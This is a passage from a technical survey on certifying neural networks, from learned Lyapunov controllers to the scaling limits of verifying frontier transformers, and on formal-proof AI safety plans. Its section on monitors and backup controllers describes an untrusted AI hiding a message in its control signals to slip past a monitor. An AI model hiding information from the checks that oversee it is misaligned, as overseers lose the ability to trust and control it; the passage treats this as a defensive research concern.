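Yang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together and check the result with α,β-CROWN. They choose a form for V that is positive everywhere except at the target, either a quadratic or a network plus a weighted distance, so only the decrease condition needs a proof. For every state x in a box, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ c, or that V decreases and the next state is in the box. If bound propagation cannot settle this, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces.

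During training, a gradient attack searches for states that violate the condition, and the networks learn to remove the violations. This does not make the bounds on whole boxes tight. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on the bounds themselves. The method splits difficult boxes during training and then passes the pieces to the verifier. The table gives the volume of the certified region and the verification time for each method, with Shi and colleagues' method in the last two columns.

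| System | States | Trained on violations | Trained on bounds | Share of box certified | Boxes visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 1.8 s | 88% | 12 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | No model | 1.35 in 2.7 s | 8% | 17,940 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 in 1.1 h | 54 in 49 s | 1% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor with sensors only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 h | 0.1% | 2.7 billion |

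In the last row, the controller uses an estimate of the state instead of the state itself. A second network computes this estimate from the sensor readings, and the four estimation errors count as additional states.

The share of the box falls largely because of geometry. A region that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box has the same volume as a box 46% as wide in each direction. The number of boxes visited is a more serious problem, because halving a box's width in every direction gives 64 pieces with six states and 256 with eight.

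The times in the table exclude training time. With training included, Shi and colleagues needed 1.5 hours for the six-state quadrotor, compared with 1.2 hours for the earlier method, although their certified region was 16 times as large. For the eight-state system, they needed 2.8 hours, compared with 9 for the earlier method. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished checking that system after 12 hours.

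All these networks are tiny. The pendulum's controller has three hidden layers of eight neurons, and the controllers for the larger systems have one hidden layer. Bound propagation can handle image classifiers with tens of thousands of neurons, but only for small perturbations around one image. A Lyapunov condition must hold over a whole region of states, so the main limit is the number of state variables. The 30-state humanoid is not directly comparable, because SOS methods usually produce linear or polynomial controllers.

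Continuous time is harder for these verifiers because ∇V · f contains many products, which linear bounds enclose poorly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a full proof for the pole on a cart that took 21 hours. The certified region was about 330 times as large as the one from Shi and colleagues' method in the same comparison. For the six-state quadrotor, a 58-hour run proved only that trajectories starting in the set where V ≤ 0.2 stay there. It checked the decrease condition only where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, a band that any escaping trajectory would have to cross.

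The same method produced a controller for a quadrotor with 12 states, and more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. The controller may well be stable, but V does not prove it, because a long enough gradient attack found states where V did not decrease.

### Error in the model of the environment

Every certificate in this section applies to the equations for f, which only approximate a physical system. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known. Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty only in the starting state. Their model quadrotor weighs exactly 0.486 kg, flies without wind and moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, whereas a real one has a slightly different mass and moves continuously.

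A model error can enter the proof as a disturbance w, the difference between the true next state and the predicted one. Li and colleagues replace the decrease condition with

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) never exceeds a known number ν. If V(x) ≤ c, the next value is at most (1 − κ)c + ν, which is no larger than c as long as ν ≤ κc. The state then stays in the region, but it may no longer converge to the target.

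In the two-state example, the next state becomes 0.9x + w, and the certificate is

0.9‖x‖² + 10‖w‖² − ‖0.9x + w‖² = ‖0.3x − 3w‖².

So ψ(w) = 10‖w‖². For the unit disc, c = 1, and the condition ν ≤ κc allows errors of length up to 0.1 per step. This is the largest safe bound, because an outward push of more than 0.1 would move a state on the edge out of the disc. If the error never exceeds ω, the state ends up within 10ω of the target. A constant push of 0.05 reaches this limit, since the system then comes to rest 0.5 from the target.

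Errors that vanish at the target are less harmful. For example, if the input is up to 50% stronger or weaker than the model predicts, the next state lies between 0.85x and 0.95x, and the system still converges.

Including the disturbance makes the proof larger. If each of six states can have its own error, the polynomials have 12 variables instead of 6. For V of degree four and cubic dynamics in continuous time, this raises the number of equations from 924 to 18,564. A verifier that splits boxes must also split them along the disturbance directions.

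The bound on w must come from outside the certificate and hold at every state in the region. Measurements at sampled states establish it only if one also knows how quickly the error can change between them. Even then, a grid with 20 points per axis has 64 million points for a system with six state variables. If f is replaced with a network trained on recorded data, α,β-CROWN can verify a controller against that network, but the proof covers only the network's predictions, and their error still needs a bound.

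## What the requirements become for a frontier language model

The controllers in the previous section had only a few neurons. A language model has millions for every word it reads, and it uses operations that the ReLU encoding does not cover. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and represent each token as a vector. In each layer, a step called attention updates every vector with information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to score every possible next token.

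### Encoding the parts

Before each step, the model normalises the vector x by dividing it by its root mean square. One extra variable σ ≥ 0 and the normalised vector z describe this exactly:

σ² = (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε, σzᵢ = gᵢxᵢ.

Here ε is a small constant and the gᵢ are trained weights. The square root and the division have become quadratic equations.

Attention computes a query q from the current token's vector, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the vector at each position j up to the current one. All three are linear functions of the normalised vectors. The score of position j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√m, where m is the length of a key. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

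aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ),

and the output is Σ aⱼvⱼ. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

Stacking attention layers raises the polynomial degree quickly. Even without the softmax exponentials, the attention output Σ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ is cubic in the layer's input, so ten such layers would give degree 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Giving every attention score and layer output its own variable keeps all the equations quadratic but makes the semidefinite program larger.

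The exponential is not a polynomial, so it needs upper and lower bounds. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) works with tⱼ, the logarithm of the weight aⱼ. The lower bound, aⱼ ≥ exp(tⱼ), is a convex constraint that some interior-point solvers accept directly. The upper bound is the straight line between the curve's endpoints over the interval of possible tⱼ values. If that interval has width w and aⱼ is at most u, the line exceeds the exponential by at most uw²/8. For u = 0.5, that is about 0.0006 when w = 0.1 and 0.06 when w = 1.

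Many current models use gated hidden units. Each computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through the smooth curve g/(1 + e^(−g)), and multiplies the result by the other. The curve needs an enclosure like the one for tanh, and the product adds one quadratic equation, so each hidden unit has two variables.

Ataei proves that certification is hard because of the product of query and key, not the softmax. With a fixed query, an algorithm finds a single head's exact worst case in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids. If the query and a key both vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens, because the score can encode the best way to cut a graph in two. Once the score can move by a little more than 1, no polynomial-time method, including SDPs at any fixed level, can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the head's output range, unless P = NP.

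### Variables per token

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish those models' dimensions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the dimensions of an open-weight model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, that model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

Of the model's 93 layers, 92 each contain 896 feed-forward networks, called experts, and use 16 of them for each token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units. The remaining layer has 33,792 hidden units, according to SemiAnalysis. One token therefore uses 92 × 16 × 3,072 + 33,792, or about 4.6 million, hidden units, not counting shared experts that process every token.

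The table compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Llama model, from 2024, has 126 layers, each with 53,248 hidden units. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis lists six selected experts and one shared expert per layer, each with 3,072 units, and *DeepSeek V4* gives 61 layers. The memory column assumes one variable per hidden unit and no others.

| Model | Parameters | Hidden units per token | One level-one matrix | Hidden units if any expert could be selected |
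|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6.7 million | 360 TB | 6.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4.6 million | 166 TB | 253 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1.3 million | 14 TB | 72 million |

Llama has a seventh of Kimi K3's parameters but needs a larger matrix, because the matrix's size depends on the number of activations, not the number of weights. Trained weights are fixed, so they enter the SDP as coefficients. Only activations need variables, because they change with the input. Each additional token adds another set of activations but uses the same weights.

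The last column matters because a change in the input can change which experts the model selects. Let rₑ be the model's preference for expert e, tₑ a variable that is 0 or 1, and θ a threshold. The constraints

tₑ(rₑ − θ) ≥ 0, (1 − tₑ)(θ − rₑ) ≥ 0, Σ tₑ = 16

describe the selection. A certificate must then include every expert that bounds on the rₑ cannot exclude.

A fuller count for Kimi K3, assuming two normalisations per layer, looks like this:

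| Part | Polynomial description | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Exact | 1.3 million per token |
| Gated hidden units | Enclosed curve, exact product | 9.1 million per token |
| Attention scores | Exact | 2,304 per pair of positions |
| Exponentials and weights | Enclosed curve, exact division | 4,608 per pair of positions |

The first two rows add at least 15 million constraints per token. The last two rows cover only the 24 layers with softmax attention, which have 96 heads each. At about 4,000 tokens, the softmax weights alone outnumber the hidden units.

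The other 69 layers use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a running summary that each token updates. ApXML's *Kimi K3* gives a head dimension of 128, and a head of that size usually stores 128 × 128 numbers. Together, the heads in these layers would add 109 million variables per token, unless the verifier expands the summary into products between pairs of tokens.

### Token positions in one clique

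Splitting the matrix by layer saves a lot of memory for the feed-forward networks. The experts in Kimi K3 take a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers as input, so the block for one token and one layer has 52,736 rows and takes 22 GB. All 92 layers take 2.0 TB per token, compared with 166 TB for a single matrix.

Attention limits this saving. Each attention score multiplies vectors from two positions, and every position attends to all earlier ones, so the sparsity graph joins every pair of positions and the whole text forms one clique. With 7,168 numbers per token, a text of 1,000 tokens gives a block of 7.2 million rows for each softmax layer, which takes 411 TB to store. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, one block would take about 450 million TB.

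Kimi K3 also links distant layers. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes a second kind of attention that runs across depth, between eight blocks of 12 layers. A layer in the last block can read the outputs of all seven earlier blocks, which adds as many as 50,176 variables per token to that layer's clique.

### Semidefinite bounds on one attention head

Ataei tested a level-one relaxation on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers. A head reads each token through only 192 numbers, which shrinks the matrix. It still grows with the text:

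| Tokens | Matrix rows | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 965 | 22 s |
| 9 | about 1,737 | 115 s |
| 13 | about 2,509 | 382 s |

The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. If that growth continued to 1,000 tokens, one head would take about five and a half years.

Every token's normalised vector could vary within a ball around its original value, and the quantity to bound was the head's output in one direction. When the radius was 0.1% of each vector's length, the gap was at most 10% of the output's range in every case. At 1%, the gap was that small in only 37% of cases. CROWN's gaps were a median 8 to 22 times larger, but it computed each bound in about 0.02 seconds or less.

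A smaller relaxation would use one block per key, containing only the query, that key and its weight. The number of blocks then grows linearly with the length of the text, and Ataei's main accuracy guarantee still holds. Ataei did not measure how much looser the bounds become.

### Hardware, sparsity and closed-form bounds

The largest network with an SDP-derived bound is still the 65,000-neuron image classifier from SDP-CROWN. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many hidden units when processing one token and 70,000 times as many when processing 1,000. The ratio is larger for methods that solve the full SDP, because Chiu and colleagues consider solving it prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons.

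Adding hardware alone would help little. A cluster of 10,000 processors with 100 GB each has 1,000 TB of memory, enough to store one copy of the dense matrix for a two-token input but not a three-token one. Since the matrix grows with the square of the text's length, a thousand times more memory allows only about 32 times as many tokens.

Sparsity considerably reduces the memory needed. For 1,000 tokens, the dense matrix would take 166 million TB, while the feed-forward and softmax blocks take about 12,000 TB. The same cluster could hold one copy of these blocks for about 230 tokens. A solver needs several copies, and these estimates leave out the linear attention layers, the second variable per hidden unit and any change of experts. Even so, memory does not rule out an SDP for a short text on very large hardware.

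Closed-form bounds such as SDP-CROWN never build the matrix, so their memory grows roughly in proportion to the activations and weights. Chiu and colleagues report that ordinary bound propagation already reaches networks with millions of neurons. But the SDP-CROWN formulas are for ReLU layers, so attention, gating and normalisation would need new ones. Ataei has a fast method for a single attention head. It bounds the attention weights, then moves as much weight as those bounds allow to the keys with the largest values. Given bounds on the scores and values, it handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds. But it ignores the link between a key's score and its value, and its median gap on GPT-2 was about 20% of the output's range even at the smallest radius.

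### Whether the bound would still be informative

If each layer's enclosure grows 10% faster than the true set of outputs, the final enclosure is about 7,000 times too wide after 93 layers. A method could therefore fit in memory and still return a bound too loose to prove anything.

Normalisation is one source of this growth. If a vector x with d coordinates moves by at most ρ in Euclidean length, the quadratic part of the change in its mean square is at most ρ²/d. A method that bounds each xᵢ² separately allows every coordinate to move by ρ at once, so its bound is ρ², which is d times as large, or 7,168 times for Kimi K3. A level-one SDP bounds the squares together and gives the exact bound of ρ²/d.

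Ataei measured the same effect on whole GPT-2 blocks, each with attention and a feed-forward network. The theory predicted that bound propagation would overestimate the second-order part of a block's response by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. Second-order terms matter little for very small perturbations, so the total bound can still be useful there. SDPs that link the operations inside a block could remove much of the overestimate, but Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

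Attention is sensitive to small changes, which makes deep networks harder to certify. When each normalised vector in GPT-2 could move by up to 1% of its length, the upper limit on a head's most uncertain attention weight was a median of 14 times the lower limit. A perturbation can grow much larger between the input and a later layer, and if it does, the accuracy guarantees for small radii no longer help.

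### Transformers verified so far

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* introduced the first verifier for transformers in 2020, using linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved its treatment of products in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then xy is at most 1 + x − y and also at most 1 − x + y. The 2020 method uses the same one of these two bounds for every product. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average of both and adjust the weight for each product with gradient steps.

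The tests covered sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Each input region was a ball around the vector of a single word. On the six-layer models, the new method proved robustness at radii up to 3.6 times as large as before. Those models have 512 hidden units per layer, or 3,072 per word across all six layers, about 1/1,500 of Kimi K3's count per word. Their normalisation also omits division by the standard deviation, one of the hard operations.

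*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the tightest softmax bound possible when each score has its own limits. To minimise a weighted average of values, the method gives the keys with the smallest values their highest allowed scores and the others their lowest. With K keys sorted by value, it needs to check only K + 1 cut-offs between the two groups.

On a small image model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the certified share from 20% to 78% when every pixel could change by 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On synthetic attention problems, it fell from 18% with four tokens to zero with 32. Part of this decline reflects lower robustness, since the margin left by the best attack also shrank, from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128. But the gap between that margin and the proved bound stayed near 0.5 throughout.

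Other work directly certifies robustness to word substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how fast a classifier's output can change and reports 84.3% certified accuracy on film reviews. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the second derivatives, which raised certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. Both methods train the model to be easier to certify.

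*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to larger models, including ChatGPT-3.5. It generates 1,000 reworded copies of an input and uses the model's answers to certify how many words can change without altering the result. Such guarantees are statistical and apply to the smoothed system, not the original network.

### Text and perturbation balls

A small change to a pixel gives another image, but most points near a word's vector do not correspond to any word. A small ball around the input may therefore contain no alternative text. A ball large enough to contain a synonym also contains many meaningless vectors, and perhaps words with a different meaning. No ball around a fixed input covers the insertion or deletion of a word, because these edits change the number of vectors.

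Listing the allowed substitutions avoids these problems. Ataei can compute the exact worst case over such lists for one head in polynomial time. If each of 20 tokens has ten candidates, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but the algorithm solves only ten problems, one for each candidate at the query position. The method requires each vector to depend only on its own token. After the first attention layer, the last vector depends on all 20 choices, so its list could have 10²⁰ entries.

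Claims about all prompts are broader still. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, which gives about 10²⁶¹ sequences of length 50. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes outputs may have to try every sequence. This limit does not apply to an SOS certificate, which also uses the weights. The paper also argues against a global Lipschitz bound, because distances between word vectors do not describe changes to text and a small Lipschitz constant prevents the sharp attention that some tasks need.

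Generating text makes certification harder because the model appends each token it chooses to the text and runs again, so a tiny change that alters one choice can change everything after it. Proving that an answer stays the same requires proving at every step that the chosen token still scores higher than all the others, even though several are often nearly equally good. If the proof must also cover different answers, the SDP needs selection variables for the whole vocabulary at each step, or 164 million for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

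The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples its tokens at random can produce any output that the sampling rule does not exclude. It is therefore more useful to ask how likely an output is than whether it can occur. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies this question for a transformer that plans manufacturing steps. It turns the model, which has 100% test accuracy, into a Markov chain (a system of states with fixed transition probabilities) to find failures that the tests miss.

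*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a language model's answer violates a requirement, for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Suppose a search has found acceptable answers with total probability 0.90 and violations with total probability 0.02. The true probability of a violation then lies between 0.02 and 0.10, and further search narrows the range. This method works at a much larger scale than any SDP because it runs the model on one fixed prompt at a time. Its bounds therefore don't apply to a prompt that differs by even one word.

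## What this means for plans to certify frontier AI

No existing method can prove a useful property of a whole frontier model over a large set of prompts, yet several well-known AI safety plans depend on mathematical proof. The scaling limits matter most to plans that must prove properties of the model's own network, and much less to plans that prove properties of its outputs or of a smaller system around it.

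### What each plan would certify

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot prove a false theorem. Under their plan, computer chips would run a program only if it came with a machine-checkable proof that it met a specification. DNA synthesisers and drones would also require a proof before acting. The programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof.

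Tegmark describes a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for its algorithm. Tegmark's group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The theorem is about the code, so the network's size doesn't affect the proof once the code exists. But nobody has extracted code that does what a frontier language model does.

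*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general design with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. The proof may cover the AI itself or only its output. In one example, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier proves that the two programs do the same thing. The language model can be any size because the proof does not cover it. Another example is a household robot that runs on a vision-language model. A proof that the robot never harms anyone has to cover this model, unless a separate system checks every action.

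The same scaling limits can also apply to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned world models, and specifications that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as harm. If the statement to prove contains a network, the verifier has to bound that network's output too. This is feasible for a small network that predicts a pendulum's motion, but a network that predicts how people react to a text could be as hard to certify as the language model. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, so testing such a network does not replace certifying it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests learning a simpler symbolic model alongside the predictive one and measuring the error between them, so that the verifier can work on the simpler model.

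The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest effort discussed here, the £59 million programme *Safeguarded AI*. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA said it had dropped a planned machine-learning team because it expected many of the capabilities the team would develop to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

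The programme now builds tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs, and it applies them first to cybersecurity. Eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. None of this work requires certifying a frontier model. The thesis does include neural networks as controllers, for example of a power grid. Ammann thinks closed-form proofs about them may be intractable and proposes trained certificates, such as the learned Lyapunov functions of the earlier controllers. The main limit on these is the number of state variables.

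### Objections about the world and the specification

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes five objections to the first two proposals. Most of them would stand even if computing a proof took no time:

- Proofs are about formal models, not the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only against programming errors. By one analysis, such errors account for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.
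- The worst threats are too complex to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
- Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
- AI will help with proving theorems, but probably not with modelling until it is already dangerous.
- A buyer cannot easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one that the proof describes.

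Ammann answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be vague as long as everything it implies is true. For instance, it could include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, which requires much less data than predicting the temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of membrane, instead of a whole body, and check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss another danger Dickson mentions, a harmful sequence inserted into human DNA by gene editing, which would need a separate test.

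On the last objection, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine.

The dispute is then whether a vague but true model can prove anything useful. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls this idea "risible", and another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This can work for an electrical grid, where demand stays between known limits. For a chatbot, the set would have to include people who misread or misuse an answer, so almost no answer could be proved safe. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommends it for grids, supply chains and similar systems. This is a large concession, because conversation is a central use of frontier language models.

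Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But people may not be able to audit an accurate model inside a large network, and a verifier may not be able to handle it.

Small errors in the world model also limit how long a guarantee lasts. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. One remedy is to verify the system for a short period and shut it down unless a new proof is ready before that period ends.

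Specifications are hard to write even for pure software. In the online discussion of Dickson's article, one commenter points out that a program can carry a proof that it has no buffer overflows, but nobody knows how to specify that it will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. Omohundro responds by proposing infrastructure designed so that people can verify it. A server with a proof of security is safe from any attack its specification covers, whatever program sends it, so the sender needs no certificate. Servers without such proofs stay exposed, and Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous.

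In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools for writing verified software but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety. ARIA's programme has since moved towards this narrower use, to make society more resilient.

### Certifying a monitor and a backup

An untrusted AI can run a physical system safely if a monitor checks its actions and a simple backup controller can take over. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. In the earlier two-state example, x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the backup is u = −x, which provably keeps the state in the safe square, where both coordinates are between −1 and 1.

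An AI of any size can now choose u. The monitor computes x + 0.1u and accepts the choice only if the result is in the square. Otherwise the backup acts. At x = (0.9, 0), for example, the monitor rejects u = (2, 0), which leads to (1.1, 0), and the backup moves the state to (0.81, 0). The state therefore never leaves the square, and the proof has two variables however large the AI is. If the model's predicted state can be wrong by up to 0.05 in each coordinate, the monitor should accept only predictions with both coordinates between −0.95 and 0.95. The backup remains safe because 0.9 + 0.05 is less than 1.

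Monitoring would still be useful if the guarantee were real, contrary to another objection from commenters. The guarantee is relative to a world model, and monitoring can detect when observations stop matching that model.

This architecture provides no guarantee about harms that the state variables leave out. An AI could keep a grid stable while hiding a message in its control signals. If a million solutions are valid, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. Ammann suggests proving that the accepted solution is the only valid one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give it.

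### Networks with small Lipschitz constants

Developers can also train the network to be easy to certify. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the activations never increase distances, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference between two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a single run of the network that gives a margin of m proves robustness up to a radius of m/√2.

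The result is a full proof. But tests by Chiu and colleagues showed that a bound this simple certifies images only on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Such training makes a network less flexible.

Language models need to respond more sharply to small input changes than image classifiers do, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained language models with a limit on this sensitivity. Their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time with a Lipschitz bound of 10. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a certificate. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the bound, but nobody has a fast way to prove it.

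### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p > 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change to the input shorter than

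σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter this answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. The theorem holds for any network, so a larger one only takes longer to run.

The method's guarantee is only probabilistic, because p has to be estimated by sampling. If the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies of an input, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.81σ. Using ten times as many copies raises the radius only to 4.35σ. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, not the original network.

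Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. These networks are far larger than any with an SDP bound. But a radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. If all of them change equally, each can change by only a third of a grey level.

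For text, CluCERT replaces the noise with reworded copies. That works for questions with a short list of possible answers. Long answers rarely match word for word, so a vote needs a rule for which ones count as the same, and the certificate depends on that rule.

### Compact proofs from mechanistic understanding

Someone who understands how a network works may need much less computation to prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that had learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number and then copies whatever it attends to.

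The proofs give lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, inputs:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention ranks the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and shows that these cover the rest. The third is shorter still but loses much of the accuracy. The matrix that determines attention has one main component, about 620 times as large as the next. The small remainder looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the largest error it could cause. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors grow quickly from one part of the model to the next.

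Writing these proofs by hand would not scale, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. If a layer has Lipschitz constant K, then

error after the layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error.

With K = 3, an error grows 27-fold in three layers. The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. One reason is that several features usually act on the same neuron. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. A training penalty raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%.

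Compact proofs are rigorous, but the ones so far cover average performance on a stated set of inputs. A lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy still allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of claim, which holds for every input in a small neighbourhood. It can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention for all of those inputs. This makes an interpretability finding more reliable, but it does not bound the model's behaviour on prompts outside that neighbourhood.

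### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to replace the worst-case assumption with a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They describe a heuristic estimator, which estimates a quantity from a list of arguments about it. The estimator treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated until an argument shows a connection, and each new argument can raise or lower the estimate.

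Suppose 1,000 errors each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10, but if the errors are independent and average zero, their total is typically no more than about 0.3. This is why Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic guarantees for networks whose unexplained parts look like noise.

However, the estimate is not a bound, and it can be badly wrong if an attacker or the training process has made the errors correlated. Checking the arguments shows that someone followed the method, but the answer could still be wrong.

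Wu and Hilton tested related methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a model would produce output tokens too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations worked better than ordinary sampling, but not as well as importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare token.

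### What AI provers change

Tegmark and Omohundro describe proving a theorem as a search through candidate proofs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Checking a proof is quick, and a checker for the proof language MetaMath has only 300 lines of Python, so people don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

In the discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The refutation of ETH and the optimal convergence rates for SOS show that AI has met that expectation. An AI prover could now look for new cuts, tighter relaxations of attention or better ways to split a problem. It could also formally prove that each constraint is true of the network, which would have exposed the false constraint in LipSDP.

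The SOS lower bounds for networks built from random equations limit how short any SOS certificate can be, so they hold however good the prover's search is. They do not apply to a proof assistant such as Lean, which can express Gaussian elimination, SOS, case splits and any mixture of them. Some true network properties probably have no short proof in any system, but nobody knows whether useful properties of trained networks are among them.

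Tegmark and Omohundro argue that every safe system has a proof of safety, since a computer has finitely many states and any property that can't be proved must be violated in some case. But the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. It may have to list every case, and a language model has too many possible prompts for that.

They also expect AI to split long proofs into short ones. Searching for two proofs of length n takes about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ steps, compared with 2²ⁿ for one proof of twice the length. Programmers make such splits possible by dividing code into functions with clear purposes. A trained network has layers, but simple statements about each layer often lose too much precision, as Mao and colleagues showed for convex hulls. A prover would need intermediate statements that are both short and precise, and finding them is largely the same problem as understanding how the network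 works. Writing new code with a proof may therefore be easier for an AI than proving something about an existing network.

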